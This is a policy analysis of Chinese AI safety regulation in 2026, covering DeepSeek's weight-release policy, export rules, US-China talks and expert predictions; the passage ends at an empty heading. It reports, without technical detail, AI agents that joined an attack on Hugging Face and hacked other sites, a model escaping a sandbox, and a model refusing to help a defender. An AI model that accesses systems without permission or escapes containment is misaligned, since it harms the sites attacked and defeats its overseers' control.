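In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance that CAICT helps to run. They promised to have teams responsible for safety, to test their models by attacking them, and to be more open about what the models can and cannot do. The alliance revised the text in July 2025, adding promises on frontier risks and international cooperation. Neither version includes penalties or sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

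The companies have rarely published evidence that they keep their promise of openness. In October 2026 the research company SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine leading Chinese AI companies over the past few years. The companies had published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31 models, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

The figure probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are. A count as high as 857 must include many small models and variants, and a developer might reasonably decide not to publish a new test for each. Companies also run the filing tests and send the results to the CAC without publishing them. Outsiders still cannot judge risk from unpublished results. Outside testers have generally found that Chinese models have weaker safeguards against dangerous requests than the leading American models.

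### More cautious releases

Several developers became more careful in the second half of 2026, at least about hacking. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Matt Sheehan expects a larger version of this staged release for a Chinese equivalent of Mythos.

In November Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models would soon be capable of real harm, first in hacking and then in biology.

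Developers can reduce such abilities by leaving material on hacking out of the training data. With open weights, this works better than teaching a model to refuse, because a user can remove refusals fairly easily but has to add missing knowledge. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, considers leaving the material out a good but imperfect balance of cost and effect. A user with enough data and computing power could still train the model on the missing subject. The method also does little against a model that gets around its limits through general skill at programming and planning.

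Alibaba went further and released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, so users can no longer download the full model and alter it. This gives Alibaba much more control over misuse, but customers who want the best version have to pay Alibaba for access.

### DeepSeek's release policy

DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese advocate of open weights, so its policy of 3 December attracted more attention than any of these releases. The company said it remained committed to open weights but set conditions under which it would not publish them. The policy covers risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which it defines to include people losing the ability to guide, modify or shut down a model.

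Under the policy, DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and API. Before publishing a model's weights, it must test the model without the safeguards it runs on its own servers, because the download does not include them. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek then gives the model a separate level in each of the four areas. A model could be at the lowest level for biology and the highest for hacking.

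| Level | The model's ability in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | Ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against red lines, safety measures, approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier models | As for L2, with a documented and sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

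The red lines mark risks that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that they follow a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with five kinds of red line across the four areas. To decide whether a model is near a red line, DeepSeek considers where people would use the model, who might cause harm, and which abilities would make that harm possible. DeepSeek admits that the lines rest mainly on expert judgement and a still-developing international discussion.

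刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek distinguishes between what a model can do and what it tends to do. A model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so poses a different risk from one that deceives them regularly. The distinction is sensible for loss of control but less reassuring for open weights, since anyone who downloads a model can change its tendencies.

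A more serious weakness is that the levels depend on what other companies have released. If a competitor published a model that was better at designing pathogens, DeepSeek's next model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. DeepSeek could reply that its release would add little danger once a stronger model was freely available. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every company followed the same policy, one careless developer could lower the requirements for all of them. Models at L1 do not need the red-line analysis, so if a model crossed a red line that an earlier open model had already crossed, in principle only the ordinary assessment could stop its release.

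DeepSeek also judges its own work. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and the committee decides when to invite outside experts. DeepSeek only has to document the safety margin for an L3 model internally. A committee of employees would find it hard to hold back a model that the company's investors and customers were waiting for.

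The policy is still more specific than anything the Chinese government has published on when a developer should keep weights closed. But on 4 December, the day after it appeared, 观察者网 found that DeepSeek had removed it from its website. The company may have wanted to correct the text or calm developers who feared the end of open releases, or an official may have objected, but there is no public evidence for any of these explanations. DeepSeek could also still be following the policy internally. Even so, the removal shows that outsiders can't rely much on a voluntary policy, since no law required DeepSeek to publish it or keep it available.

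### Why developers changed course

Private instructions from officials could explain some of this conduct. MOFCOM met Zhipu before the careful release of GLM-5.3, and the CAC had reportedly ordered MiniMax to add safeguards against malicious code. But Moonshot uploaded Kimi K3's weights in July, a day early, while MOFCOM was holding talks with other developers. Officials would probably have prevented that if they had ordered the whole industry to hold back powerful open models. No public report describes an order behind Tencent's or DeepSeek's decisions.

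If instructions from officials caused the change, officials may see less need for a binding rule, because they can already get what they want by calling developers. Such instructions would be a poor substitute for a rule, because officials can only give them about dangers they have noticed.

The expected export rules better explain the changes at Tencent and Moonshot. Both companies made their models worse at hacking in the weeks after MOFCOM proposed to ban exports of AI made for cyberattacks, and a model with less of this ability is easier to defend as an ordinary export. Ding and Anderson also connect the releases to the proposal. This explanation fits GLM-5.3 less well because it came out two months before the draft rules, though Zhipu knew from the talks that some restriction was likely.

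Expecting a rule can also make companies less careful. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so a developer with a model over the threshold has a reason to publish it before the final catalogue comes out, as ChinaTalk points out. If companies are being cautious because they expect a rule, their caution will fade unless the ministries eventually issue one that still addresses misuse.

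The DeepSeek policy may also anticipate rules from elsewhere. DeepSeek has users in Europe, and the policy's four risk areas closely match those in the European Union's code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Both texts use the term "systemic risk". DeepSeek's ethics committee may partly be a response to the Chinese measures of April 2026, which require companies to set up such bodies. If so, existing binding rules partly shaped a policy that looks voluntary.

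Commercial interest best explains Alibaba's choices. The company had already withheld the weights of an earlier flagship, Qwen 3 Max. In January 2026, months before MOFCOM's talks, Chinese media reported an internal dispute between engineers who wanted to release everything and managers who wanted more revenue from API access. In the same week as DeepSeek's policy, TechNode reported that Alibaba had released the weights of a much smaller Qwen4 model, which fits a common business strategy of giving away small models and charging for the best one.

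Concern for its reputation can lead a Chinese developer either to publish its model's weights or to withhold them. A director at Zhipu has said that the company has to publish its weights to enter the American market, because customers there do not trust a Chinese API. But customers may also avoid a company whose model is repeatedly used in cyberattacks, and American developers have made restricted releases of powerful hacking models look normal. This kind of caution lasts only while it is good for business. Alibaba could publish its flagship model's weights again if it began to lose developers to Moonshot, and no safety rule would prevent it.

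Most of the changes concern what users can do with a model after release, because customers, foreign governments and MOFCOM all press developers on that. Little of this pressure applies to models still being tested in-house, where an escape like the ones of summer 2026 would begin. DeepSeek's policy does call for assessments during training, so a regulator could make them mandatory without demanding something the industry has never tried. It would have to add an outside check of the results, a deadline for reporting an escape, and a penalty for ignoring either requirement.

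## Growth, competition and foreign pressure

Any rule that made developers test their models or report escapes would need the agreement of ministries whose main task is to spread AI through the economy. In its August 2025 opinions on the AI Plus initiative, the State Council set adoption targets of more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030 for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications. In the same document it called for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response, as Xi had that April, but set no figure or deadline for them.

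### Ministries with targets

The NDRC coordinates AI Plus, and MIIT leads the work on factories. In January 2026, MIIT and seven other ministries issued a guideline on "AI Plus Manufacturing" (Sun, 2026, *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*). The NDRC and MIIT both signed the May 2026 policy on agents, so the officials who would negotiate a limit on what agents may do also have to get more businesses to use agents. This probably explains why the NDRC was promising transition periods and sandboxes before anyone had published a draft law.

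These ministries have some reason to want safety rules. A factory manager will hesitate to install an agent that might delete a database, so a standard on permissions and shutdown could help MIIT meet its targets. But a containment test for a model that never leaves the laboratory would take up developers' time without increasing adoption.

The Party's plans don't rank AI development and governance. The recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan direct officials to carry out AI Plus in full and take the lead in industrial uses of AI, and the next sentence calls for better governance. *Politburo Meeting Sets Tone for "15th Five-Year Plan" Start* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Politburo called for both again on 28 April 2026. At the same meeting, Xi asked for a stronger "employment-first" policy.

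Officials are increasingly worried that AI will put people out of work. The 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework mentioned labour only briefly and vaguely, but the 2025 version predicted a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Job losses could give the growth ministries their own reason to regulate AI, since they are also responsible for employment. But the resulting rules would deal with layoffs, retraining or the pace of automation, and a national AI law could have a strong chapter on jobs but only a sentence on loss of control.

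City governments add to the pull towards growth. Many hand out compute vouchers, which repay part of what a company spends on computing power. Sun gives the amounts:

- Shenzhen gave nearly 200 million yuan (about 28 million US dollars) to some 40 companies in its first round, in March 2025.
- Hangzhou sets aside 250 million yuan a year. It repays 30% of the cost of domestic computing infrastructure and 20% of other computing costs.
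- Beijing's Yizhuang development zone offers 100 million yuan a year and repays 40% for domestic chips and 30% for others.

Local leaders have little reason to scrutinise the AI models they subsidise. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute says in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that their superiors judge them on job creation, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. An AI accident would affect their record on social stability, but only after it had happened.

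### How far behind China is

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were probably six to nine months behind the best American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* collects several estimates. In September, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Epoch AI, a research institute, found a gap of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's newest model scored 65 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. Some of that difference may come from recent changes to the company's tests that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models.

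The gap had looked smaller in the spring. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) cites a popular ranking on which the top American model led by only 2.7% in March. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks observers often overrate China because they mistake government plans for achievements. She points to shortages of advanced chips, specialised training data and researchers. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic.

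The US government is trying to widen the gap. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on overseas data centres, which took effect three days later. The rule covers certain data centres that remotely provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Some operators that already do this must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States.

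Chinese developers had relied on such data centres to train their best models. VOA, citing Reuters, says Zhipu's GLM-5.5 missed its expected November release and might not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the company's major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing power. These are anonymous forecasts made within days of the rule, and both companies have an interest in how Washington enforces it.

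American developers are also acting against distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a better one. In September Anthropic said it had disrupted unauthorised distillation attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that the gains in Kimi K3 came from distillation and credited them to changes in the model's architecture. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told VOA that measures against distillation would slow smaller updates first, while the limits on computing would mostly affect the long training runs behind flagship models.

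Domestic chips can't yet fill the gap. Paul Triolo called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain such runs. Huawei's upcoming Ascend chip has about a twenty-fifth of the peak speed of Nvidia's Rubin when running a model, according to figures from Tom's Hardware.

### Does a lagging country regulate less?

A country trying to catch up will presumably avoid rules that hold back its developers. Chinese developers already find the existing rules burdensome, Graylin reports, and because they are short of computing power, each test takes up a larger share of what they have. Several people he met in Shanghai argued that American chip controls make AI less safe because developers short of computing power test less thoroughly. This argument suits companies that want more chips, but testing agents does use a lot of computing power. A developer whose flagship model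 is already late will want to use its computing power for training.

China's record only partly fits this prediction. Regulators softened the generative AI measures in 2023, when Chinese chatbots were well behind ChatGPT. But that same year the CAC held back new models for months over their political content, because it was less concerned about them falling further behind than about releasing a chatbot that might embarrass the Party.

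Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same gap. If Chinese models are too weak to be very dangerous, strict rules on frontier models would apply to almost none of them, so Beijing could adopt such rules at little economic cost to impress foreigners. But a model can trail overall and still be dangerous in one field. In July, RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 almost as good at finding software vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos, the model that most worried security officials at the time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a British sandbox the following month.

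A gap of six to nine months is also shorter than the time China takes to write most rules. A mandatory standard takes one to two years, so drafters who wait for a danger to appear in American models will usually finish after Chinese models have it too. The lag gives them early warning of the danger but doesn't make it small.

Neither prediction is reliable, because the effect of the gap depends on the rule. A duty to report escapes would place almost no burden on a lagging developer, while a long government test before release would hurt more as the gap widened and investors lost patience. The gap is therefore a better guide to which rules Beijing will avoid than to whether it will regulate at all.

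American pressure may even make Chinese developers easier to regulate. Sun argues that chip controls push them towards subsidised domestic computing, which makes them more dependent on the state and more eager to do what it wants. His examples concern chips and content, so the idea that this dependence would also help a safety regulator is a guess. But a company that moves its training from Malaysia to a state-backed data centre in China also makes that training easier for Chinese officials to inspect.

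### Hacking models and escaped agents

The clearest pressure for rules in 2026 came from American AI labs. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, recorded around the May summit, Matt Sheehan said that AI safety had been rising on Beijing's agenda before Mythos, but officials had not decided what they thought of it. People involved in the 2025 governance framework had told him much the same. He had heard conflicting accounts of the reaction to Mythos, with some officials regarding it as another cyber problem of a kind they had handled for years and others seeming shaken and wanting to talk.

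In June the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Mythos 5, according to RANE. Chinese banks and power companies therefore couldn't use it to find weaknesses in their own software, while American agencies presumably could. In May, ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, had worried that by the time Chinese developers built an equivalent, other countries might have repaired their software, leaving China the easiest target for criminals.

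American AI agents then began accessing outside systems without permission. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the July attack on Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged its agents had hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. By September, Wang Lihong of the CAC could cite real cases to support a rule on loss of control, whereas before July Chinese officials who wanted one had to rely on laboratory tests and forecasts.

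The incidents also gave Beijing an excuse to see the problem as American. Kristy Loke points out in the Asia Society collection that Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to defend itself after an American model refused to help. A Chinese official could conclude that China should export more models and doesn't need new rules at home.

Biological weapons have caused less alarm in Beijing. Sheehan suggested that Beijing worries less than Washington about attacks by foreign terrorists, though he called the idea half-baked. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official, disagreed, saying the Party plans for worst cases more than any other government he knows. He suspected instead that Chinese officials doubted AI would add much to existing dangers. If Gewirtz is right, a rule on biological misuse is more likely than if Sheehan is, because a convincing test result could remove that doubt.

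### Talks with Washington

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted Washington to lift its export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). No second round followed for two years.

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", so the talks began with misuse by criminals and terrorists and avoided what the two states do themselves. In September the delegations met in the United States as part of trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each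 other and to hold another round of talks in November.

In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China Central Television, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, on what China and the US might discuss in their November AI dialogue. The two sides would define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if someone failed to report. The writer had spoken to people close to the Chinese negotiators, so the list is probably a fair guide to what they were considering, though not an official agenda.

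An agreement like that would put pressure on China to change its rules. Beijing can't warn Washington within hours that a Chinese model has escaped unless the developer has told Beijing first, and no Chinese rule clearly requires it to. The CAC could close that gap with a short departmental rule or an addition to its cybersecurity reporting rules. Officials could instead rely on a list of phone numbers at the ten or so leading companies, which would be quicker to arrange but easier for a frightened company to ignore.

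It is unclear whether the November round took place. Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin published a column by Gilad Abiri that treated the talks as still to come and argued that they should next address what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December the governments had not announced a shared definition of an incident or any duty for developers.

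Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is more general. Xi asks both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, and neither his statement nor Bessent's includes any request to companies.

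The dialogue is part of the trade talks, so disputes over chips can easily disrupt it. The new computing rule came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still greeted Trump at the airport, and both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. For now, Beijing seems to value the relationship enough to keep talking.

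In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects little from talks because he thinks Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. He wants maximum pressure through export controls. That pressure could confirm Chinese suspicions. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that state media already claim Washington confuses AI safety with a blockade. Officials who believe this will be slow to support any rule that resembles an American request.

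The United States also has few binding AI rules for China to match. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In November he said that he and Xi both wanted regulation. Chinese ministries that prefer voluntary standards can cite whichever remark supports their position.

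### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has more control over the agenda in its own international body, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. Graylin reports that the members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Serbia and Brazil but no major Western democracy, and describes the organization's work as infrastructure and training for developing countries. Cheung and Wang report that the NDRC published an accompanying eight-point action plan, so a ministry responsible for growth has a leading role here too.

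Graylin thinks China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the United Nations agrees on anything binding, but that in practice the organisation will complement the UN's own plans for training and shared computing power. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for Sinica, a podcast and newsletter on China, doubts that the organisation will gain much support, because several earlier Chinese-led bodies faded away.

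The organisation puts little direct pressure on Chinese developers. Its members mostly want cheap models, skills and equipment, so strict limits on open weights would make China a less attractive partner. It could matter indirectly if a Chinese model caused damage in a member country, because Beijing would then have to explain what its law had required of the developer.

China's separate agreement with Australia may be a better test of its interest in safety. In November Premier Li Qiang and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese agreed to a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, according to United Daily News. Runaway agents have already hacked an Australian government site, and Australia has less reason than most members of the Shanghai body to avoid discussing safety.

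### Control as a condition of growth

Many Chinese officials would reject the idea that safety and growth are rivals. Sheehan sees a sequence of "control, harness, govern" in both internet and AI policy. Regulators first secure political control of a new technology. Once they feel comfortable, the government promotes its use across the economy, and later deals with the social damage. For AI, he dates the control phase to 2021–2023 and treats AI Plus as the second phase. The April 2026 rule on companion services, which addresses addiction and risks to children, marks the beginning of the third.

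In this account, the CAC's early rules helped growth because leaders who trusted chatbots not to spread dissent could tell every ministry to use them. Schaefer goes further, saying Xi now ranks stability ahead of near-term gains from AI. She thinks this explains why Beijing is willing to slow some releases and refuse some foreign chips.

The actual history is less orderly than this sequence. Beijing launched Internet Plus in 2015 and passed the Cybersecurity Law in 2016, but it didn't pass the Personal Information Protection Law until 2021. The "govern" phase can therefore begin anywhere from one to six years after the push for adoption, a range too wide to predict when a rule on severe risk would come.

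The argument that control supports growth is also stronger for some dangers than others. Companies want reliable agents, and parents will object to chatbots that harm their children. But few buyers ask whether a developer could contain its next model during testing. If that model escaped, the whole industry might suffer, but no single company gains enough from preventing an escape to justify the expense. This is a common reason for governments to regulate, but it doesn't come from AI Plus.

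Mandatory safety work can crowd out voluntary testing. Sheehan said in May that Chinese developers tested for frontier risks far less than American ones, partly because the heavy compliance work their government already demands leaves them little appetite for voluntary tests. Graylin likewise found that most Chinese developers treat safety as a compliance matter and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities.

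Triolo came back from the same conference more hopeful, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes had become much better at evaluating frontier models. Both accounts are believable because Graylin was mostly describing companies and regulators, while Triolo was describing research institutes. But Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to another developer's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model.

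### Where one aim gave way

The cases in which officials had to choose show more than the slogans do.

| Case | What gave way | What prevailed |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Strict duties on accuracy and training data | Growth |
| First year of filing, 2023 | Launch dates of new models | Control of content |
| Nvidia's H200 chips, 2026 | Developers' access to computing power | Independence from American suppliers |
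| Sale of Manus, April 2026 | A 2-billion-dollar sale to Meta | Keeping AI technology under Chinese control |
| Draft export restrictions, October 2026 | Tight control of open weights | Open-source development |

China probably gave up the most by turning down Nvidia's H200 chips. According to Fudan University, Washington approved purchases by about ten Chinese companies in the spring, with up to 75,000 chips each, or as many as 750,000 in all. Gewirtz said that Chinese regulators were stopping companies from buying Nvidia chips because they feared giving Washington leverage. Fudan puts more of the blame on American conditions, which included a share of the revenue for the US government and inspection on American soil, where Chinese officials feared tampering. According to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*, Nvidia said in November that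 it had stopped shipping these products to China.

Manus had moved to Singapore, taken American investment and served mostly foreign customers, and Meta had promised to close Manus's remaining operations in China. Sun reports that the Chinese authorities still barred its founders from leaving the country, then blocked the deal with Meta in a one-line statement that cited only "laws and regulations".

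Beijing will therefore accept large losses for its AI industry when it sees a threat to political control or national independence. It has not yet accepted losses that large to reduce severe AI risk. The nearest case is the CAC's reported order to MiniMax to add safeguards against malicious code, which probably cost the company little. No ministry is publicly known to have delayed a Chinese model because it might escape or help someone build a weapon.

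## What specialists predicted, and how the predictions have fared

Specialists on Chinese AI policy have predicted rules on severe risk since 2024, so a few of their predictions are now old enough to check. Almost none included a date or a probability. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, wrote of "potential regulatory interventions". The law firm Bird & Bird (2025) told clients that a unified AI law might take years. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, set out the conditions under which Beijing would stop companies from publishing model weights. A prediction that regulation is possible can hardly be wrong, so the verdicts in the table depend partly on how strictly one reads each prediction.

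| Who | When | Prediction | Grounds | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheehan | Aug 2024 | Safety work will grow; rules may follow, perhaps with required tests | Third Plenum's call for oversight; warnings from leading scientists | Much more guidance; no required test for severe risk |
| Bird & Bird | Mar 2025 | A unified AI law may take years | No official draft, despite two years in State Council plans | Right so far |
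| Geopolitechs | Sept 2025 | The CAC is in no rush to issue binding law | A calmer period after the 2023 rules; yearly framework updates instead | Right on severe risk, wrong on AI companions |
| Sheehan and Singer | Oct 2025 | Standards are coming, and "possibly regulations" | Earlier guidance soon became standards | Mandatory agent standard in drafting; nothing final on severe risk |
| Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin | July 2026 | Rules for particular sectors first, a national law later | AI's uses differ too much for one law | On course |
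| Kendra Schaefer | July 2026 | More capability testing before release, and stricter release rules | Xi's speech | Draft export limits; no compulsory capability test |
| Xiaomeng Lu | July 2026 | Unsure whether words will become action | Modest duties on foundation models so far | Still open |
| Rebecca Arcesati | July 2026 | Either more safety research or a tighter grip on industry | Unclear what leaders mean by loss of control | Tighter grip on exports; effect on research unclear |
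| Webster | Aug 2026 | Curbs on open weights only if risks outweigh benefits | Open release still serves Beijing well | Right so far |
| Brian Tse | Sept 2026 | A mandatory standard on agent safety, the world's first | Drafting had begun | Still in drafting |

Predictions of delay have been the most accurate. Bird & Bird's was fairly safe, since no ministry had published a draft. Geopolitechs was describing the CAC's mood more than forecasting, but anyone who relied on it would have been surprised three months later, when the agency published draft rules on companion services. It finalized them in April 2026. The CAC was therefore willing to write binding law quickly, but it did so to address emotional dependence and protect children.

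Sheehan and Singer had good reasons to expect standards. TC260 drafted a plan for AI safety standards four months after the first governance framework, and ten days after the second, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Their most accurate prediction has been that content controls would remain the leading area of binding regulation. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement to labelling requirements and new rules for particular sectors.

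None of the 2024 or 2025 predictions in the table mentions export controls. But MOFCOM, the trade ministry, wrote the first draft rule that would attach legal duties to a model's size and ability. Specialists had been watching the CAC and the standards bodies, which was reasonable given the record.

### Schaefer's test

Schaefer's prediction is the easiest to check because she said what would happen and roughly when. In DigiChina's July forum, she wrote that Xi's speech would "most likely" lead "in the immediate future" to more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what companies could release.

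Less than five months later, she is perhaps half right. Companies must register some exports of AI technology, and several developers have become more careful about hacking. But the export draft limits what leaves China, and no published rule requires developers to measure a model's dangerous abilities before releasing it.

Two announcements from late 2026 suggest why. On 4 November, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary pact on AI agents. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026), they promised risk assessments, monitoring and circuit breakers against agents that exceed their permissions or go out of control. On 2 December, MIIT said it would seek comment on a proposed mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that the standard would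 bar robots from encouraging emotional dependence and let users switch off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. Officials and companies thus addressed loss of control through promises and emotional dependence through a proposed legal duty.

Schaefer may simply have been early. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that the balance between control and growth moves in cycles, depending on how China sees its technology and its economy. Lu similarly attributes Xi's new emphasis on safety to Chinese models having nearly caught up. Events in 2027 could test both accounts. If confidence encourages control, Beijing should become less inclined to make rules as the American limits on overseas computing put Chinese developers further behind.

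### The safety institute

In 2024 Sheehan also suggested watching for a Chinese body similar to the British and American AI safety institutes, which test frontier models. He wrote that creating one would be a strong sign of concern about AI risk.

China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) six months later, at the Paris summit in February 2025. Its leaders include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computing, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Its founding document calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that could threaten human existence. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. It was a coalition of existing institutions, which spared the government from choosing among them, and its main job was to represent China abroad.

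Some members of CnAISDA test models, notably the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, but China still lacks the supervision system that many observers expected after the Third Plenum. Geopolitechs predicted that the planned world AI organisation would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. That organisation now exists and could take over CnAISDA's diplomacy, but this would not give China anyone to inspect AI laboratories.

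### What would make Beijing close the weights

Webster, who edits DigiChina, considered four developments that might turn Beijing against open weights.

He thought a threat to Party rule was unlikely, because dissidents would need costly hardware to run the best models and would then have to reach the public through platforms that check identities and monitor users. He found cyberattacks a more plausible trigger, but China already considers itself vulnerable to foreign hackers, and an attacker needs skill and computing power as well as a model. A demonstration that AI could help someone make a pathogen might alarm leaders, though they could respond by having developers remove dangerous material from training data. An accident at an American company might also come first and give Beijing time to block similar releases.

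Webster concluded that officials would step in only when risks they could not reduce outweighed the benefits. The October draft fits this prediction, because MOFCOM promised automatic licences for open-source work. But the prediction would be hard to prove wrong, since almost any government could say the same about almost any technology. More usefully, Webster observed that companies might decide for themselves that some models were unsafe to publish. DeepSeek adopted a policy for such cases less than four months later, although it soon removed the policy from its website.

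The blog Gradient Flow was also roughly right in July, when it did not expect Chinese open models to disappear but no longer took future releases for granted. Alibaba has since withheld the weights of its newest flagship model. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, had expected Xi to endorse open source more strongly if the leaders were fully committed to it. Xi began his conclusion with an old saying about wise people adapting to change, which Sheehan took as a possible hint that the policy could change too.

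Webster ended by questioning whether it makes sense to ask why Beijing has not restricted open weights, since the question assumes that Beijing should have done so by now. He compared it to the years American scholars spent asking why a richer China had not become a democracy. The same doubt applies to predictions about loss of control, because foreign researchers who fear it may expect Chinese leaders to eventually reach the same conclusions.

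### No usable odds

Two of the closest questions on forecasting platforms do not provide the missing probabilities. Metaculus' *How many of the following countries will enact a comprehensive national-level AI* (2025) concerns laws passed before 2030 and lists no forecasters. Even if many people had answered, their forecast would be a number of countries, which would not show the chance of a Chinese law.

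The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will China implement new national-level measures that regulate AI development* (2025) covered binding measures taking effect between May and December 2025, including export controls. The organisers later suspended the question, and its page shows no odds. The labelling rules of September 2025 would probably have made the answer yes, so a high probability would have given readers little information about rules on severe risks. A better question would specify a duty, such as testing whether a model can escape, and a deadline for a Chinese authority to make it binding.

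### The case for optimism

Optimists point first to the influence of Chinese scientists. Gao Wen, the first scientist to lecture the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper warning that if machines improved themselves until they far surpassed people, the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" without countermeasures. Yao signed similar warnings with foreign colleagues in 2023. According to Sheehan, senior academics often have more influence on policy in China than in the United States, where company executives dominate the debate. The scientists' concern then appeared in ministry guidance, in Party documents and finally in Xi's own speeches.

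Xi also sounds more worried than before. On 8 July 2026 he told China's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes the change as a move from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Optimists add that the Chinese state can quickly turn advice into binding standards once it decides to.

Some specialists also draw conclusions about cooperation. MIRI says China has "consistently signaled" its willingness to engage on global AI governance since at least 2017. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". Brian Tse was more cautious, telling Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in "how risks are framed and prioritised", as Outlook India reports. On his view, both countries could fear a model escaping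 human control while only one makes that risk a priority.

### The case against

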